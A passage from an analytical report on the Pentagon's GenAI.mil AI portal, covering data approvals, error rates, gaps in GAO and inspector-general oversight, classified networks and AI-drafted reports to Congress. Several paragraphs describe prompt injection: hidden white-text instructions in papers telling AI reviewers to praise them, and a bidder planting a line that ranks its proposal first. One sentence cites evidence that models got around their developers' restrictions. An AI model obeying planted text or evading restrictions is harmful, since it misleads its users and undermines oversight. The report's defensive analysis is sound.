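The concern that a model could get out has some basis. According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration became more cautious about AI in 2026 partly because of evidence that advanced models had got around their developers' restrictions.

Much of the seven months probably went into building the environment, since new versions of a model already on the portal can arrive much faster, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Either the department tested that version before its public release, or the approval of earlier versions largely carried over.

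The approval mainly concerns where data is held, who can reach it and what the company may do with it. OpenAI promises that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and does not train its "public or commercial models". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says more broadly that the data would not train OpenAI's models at all. OpenAI's wording would allow it to train a special model for the government on the department's prompts. There is no sign that it is doing so, and the department might want such a model, but the model's answers to one unit could include details that another unit typed in.

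The military services have not always accepted one another's approvals. The Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance", according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. A single portal for the whole department should make such disputes rarer.

### What the approval leaves out

An AI tool can comply with data security rules and still give wrong answers. For example, it could store patient data correctly but leave an allergy out of a summary. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary memorandum from the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General, identified a potential risk to patients from the use of chat tools for clinical care and records. This finding does not show that patients were harmed, and the memorandum made no recommendations at that stage.

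The error rate of GenAI.mil's models on real defense paperwork is unknown. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those rates are a poor guide to what the portal's users would see today, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and current models are much better, especially when they can search for the answer.

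People can also cause mistakes deliberately by hiding text in a document. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Some of the instructions were in white type on a white background, so a human reader would not notice them.

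The same trick could work on a military purchasing office. OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT on the portal to review procurement and contracting materials, many of which are written by bidders. A bidder could hide a line telling the model to rank its proposal first. The NSA's testers may well try such attacks, and developers train models to resist them, but no known defense catches every case. An agent that carries out several steps could do more damage, since a person may see only the final result.

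The approval also doesn't prevent staff from entering information they shouldn't. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had uploaded contracting documents marked for official use only to the public version of ChatGPT, which set off automatic security warnings. The agency said he had permission to use ChatGPT.

GenAI.mil removes much of the temptation to do this, but it makes it easier to mistakenly paste a secret passage into an unclassified tool. The department would then have to find every copy, including saved chats and any shared agent built with the document. Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined. A unit's fuel orders and leave calendar may both be unclassified, but a summary that combines them could reveal when the unit will deploy.

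### No published audit of GenAI.mil

Neither the department's inspector general nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, appears to have published a review of GenAI.mil. The closest review is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 14 October 2026. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee asked for the review in 2024, more than a year before GenAI.mil opened.

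GAO found that the working council that coordinates these efforts did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together would have helped solve. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, so GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

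The CDAO was also short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI jobs by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By then GenAI.mil had more than a million users. The office told GAO it was unlikely to fill the other seven jobs while it was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

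The seven empty jobs would matter less if the military services were doing the work themselves, as planned. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and nine had set up an oversight body or taken steps towards one. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases officials said none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the AI produced.

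Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, as GAO cautioned, and they are also a weak guide to GenAI.mil. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the findings as covering weapons as well as other projects, and the examples include target recognition. The CDAO was not among the ten organizations, so the survey could have covered GenAI.mil only if one of them had picked it as its example.

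GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staffing problem. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email.

The review also points to a difficulty in overseeing GenAI.mil. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI "use cases" in February 2026. By mid-April, users of the portal had built more than 103,000 agents. Officials evidently don't count each agent as a use case, and reviewing every agent would be impractical. But a few agents may be handling contracts or personnel decisions for a whole command, and a list of 378 official projects would not show which ones.

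GAO's other work covers parts of the same ground:

- Earlier in 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department. One involved chatbots at the Air Force, according to k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes*, and the problems across the four agencies included unclear prices and the need to keep testing a product after buying it. GAO asked the agencies to collect and share what they learned, and all four agreed.
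- For a review of generative AI across the government, GAO used the lists of AI projects that 11 agencies had submitted. The Defense Department is exempt from submitting one.
- GAO had also asked the department to finish working out which of its employees belong to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's main public report on the CDAO, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), came out in November 2024, before GenAI.mil launched. It found that the office was overdue on required work. In June 2026 the inspector general began checking the status of open recommendations from that report and four others. Two of the five reports are classified, and another two are about quantum technologies. The memo announcing the follow-up, *Follow-up Evaluation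 on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), does not mention GenAI.mil.

An audit of the portal would be feasible. The Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General followed its preliminary warning with a full report in June, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the personnel and materials he needs, so he could request the portal's log-in records and check Stanley's claim. He could also examine a sample of finished documents to get a first idea of how often human checkers miss the models' mistakes.

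### Moving to secret and top-secret networks

The department has also been preparing to use similar models on its classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

Some risks should be lower on these networks because they are cut off from the public internet, so a stranger can't plant misleading text on a web page for the model to find. But the model also can't look up current news, and someone has to bring in each update from outside. The Army's chatbot CamoGPT, for example, can process classified information but cannot access the web, according to SOAA.

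Controlling who sees what becomes harder on a classified network, where a security clearance alone does not entitle someone to read a document. The person must also need it for the job, so two analysts with the same clearance may be allowed to see different files. A model that searches shared files therefore has to check the user's permissions before it retrieves a passage. Letting it read everything and instructing it to withhold restricted material would be unsafe, because a cleverly worded question might get it to reveal that material.

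Officials want to keep the portal's models out of combat, but AI on classified networks already assists with it. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because it looks precise. In targeting, this bias may lead to a strike on the wrong building rather than just a bad office memo.

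A Marine Corps official told GAO that Responsible AI tools, which are used to check AI systems, were unavailable on classified networks. An Air Force official complained that companies revealed too little about the data and methods behind their models. Outsiders will also find it harder to learn about mistakes, because the audits may be secret. The inspector general's report on how one intelligence agency adopted Maven is one of the two classified reports in the June follow-up.

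### Is a month long enough to test a model?

Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security in early June 2026, and analysts disagree about what it means for testing. Klare sees a turn toward caution, because the memorandum orders "rigorous" measures to test and verify AI systems. Kane and Chaudhry think it puts speed first, because it also requires the department to deploy new models within a month and doesn't name an office to do the testing or provide money for it.

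Kane and Chaudhry have the better argument. An order to test rigorously has little force if nobody in particular has to carry it out, and GAO's findings on staffing suggest that the CDAO had few people to spare. A month may be enough to test a new version of a model the department already knows, in an existing environment. ChatGPT's seven months on the unclassified network suggest that a month is not enough for a new supplier.

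The NSA could ease the problem by starting earlier. An executive order that Trump issued the same week lets the agency decide which models are advanced enough to need a special review. Developers may then submit those models to the government before release, and the Pentagon would then receive models that government experts had already examined. But the scheme is voluntary, and a general search for flaws would not show how well a model handles a particular military task.

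Expansion could also make the user figures even harder to interpret, because an analyst who uses all three networks in a week could count as three users. To avoid this, officials would need to match accounts across networks or publish a separate figure for each.

### When AI drafts reports to Congress

Michael and Glassman both boasted that AI had made reports to Congress quicker or better. Lawmakers might reasonably be less pleased, because they require these reports partly so that officials will look into a subject and answer for what they find. An official who loads a stack of papers into a model and signs the result may not have looked into the subject at all. The draft will also tend to repeat what the department has already written down. If everyone in an office knows that a program is in trouble but nobody has put it in a document, the model won't have that information.

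The department's defense is practical. Michael described a tool that produces a draft, and junior staff have always drafted reports for senior officials to sign. The official who signs is equally responsible whoever wrote the draft. Congress has also added hundreds of required reports through new defense laws, according to Fortune (2026), and a report that an exhausted team submits six months late doesn't help lawmakers much either.

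This is a good defense if someone checks the draft properly. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’* says thorough human review "remains imperative", but neither Michael nor Glassman described any such review. People outside the department don't know which reports they meant, so they can't compare those reports with their source papers.

Congress also gets unreliable information that nobody has blamed on AI. For example, the agent count in Stanley's May statement was probably out of date. AI might have helped someone catch this, but only if they were careful.

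How much AI drafting weakens Congress's check on the department depends on the report. It probably does little harm to a list of equipment purchases, which staff can compare with the accounts. It could do more harm to an assessment of whether a new missile will be ready on time, because Congress is asking for a person's judgment. Committees could protect themselves with little effort by asking the department to say when it used AI, list the source papers and name the official who checked the text. Staff could then choose ten statements from a report and trace each to its source.

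### The 2027 defense authorization bill

Congress could write such a rule into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the department. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon before the fiscal 2027 bill.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senate Republicans later cited the act as S. 4784 in *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of their separate spending bill. It is unclear whether the two chambers had agreed on a final text by early December. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will lapse and lawmakers will have to reintroduce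 it.

Several outside proposals could still influence the bill or its successor. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. That proposal concerns military capabilities, so it applies more to targeting than to office paperwork. GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI staffing and cooperation, which were still open. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has removed many of the rules that slowed AI down but hasn't built the means to evaluate what it now buys.

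The most useful provision for GenAI.mil would be a modest order for the inspector general to audit the portal's user count and the accuracy of a sample of its output. Congress would receive one more report, but from the inspector general rather than the office that runs the portal.

### Fewer names on the office's website

Oversight also became harder in November 2026, when the CDAO's redesigned website stopped listing any officials except Stanley and his deputy, leaving it less clear whom to ask. Vincent reports that the department would not confirm who was running Maven, its best-known military AI system. An anonymous source told her that the program's director, Army Col. Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

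Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, who now runs an AI company, accepted that new teams reorganize. But he said that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail", and that removing the information made a hard transition harder. A former military official warned that secrecy about who is in charge raises the risk of someone misusing AI. Both were talking mainly about Maven, where mistakes can kill people. The danger is smaller for an office chatbot like GenAI.mil, but commands still need to know where to send complaints about it.

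Stanley had already promised that existing programs would continue, but Pentagon spokespersons did not directly answer Vincent's questions about Maven. Foreign intelligence services can use a staff list to choose whom to target, which is a reasonable argument for publishing fewer names, but not for omitting which teams exist and what each does.

Without that description, outsiders can't tell whether the Responsible AI Division, with its three filled jobs, survived the reorganization. Vincent's article links to an organization chart from February 2025, ten months before GenAI.mil opened.
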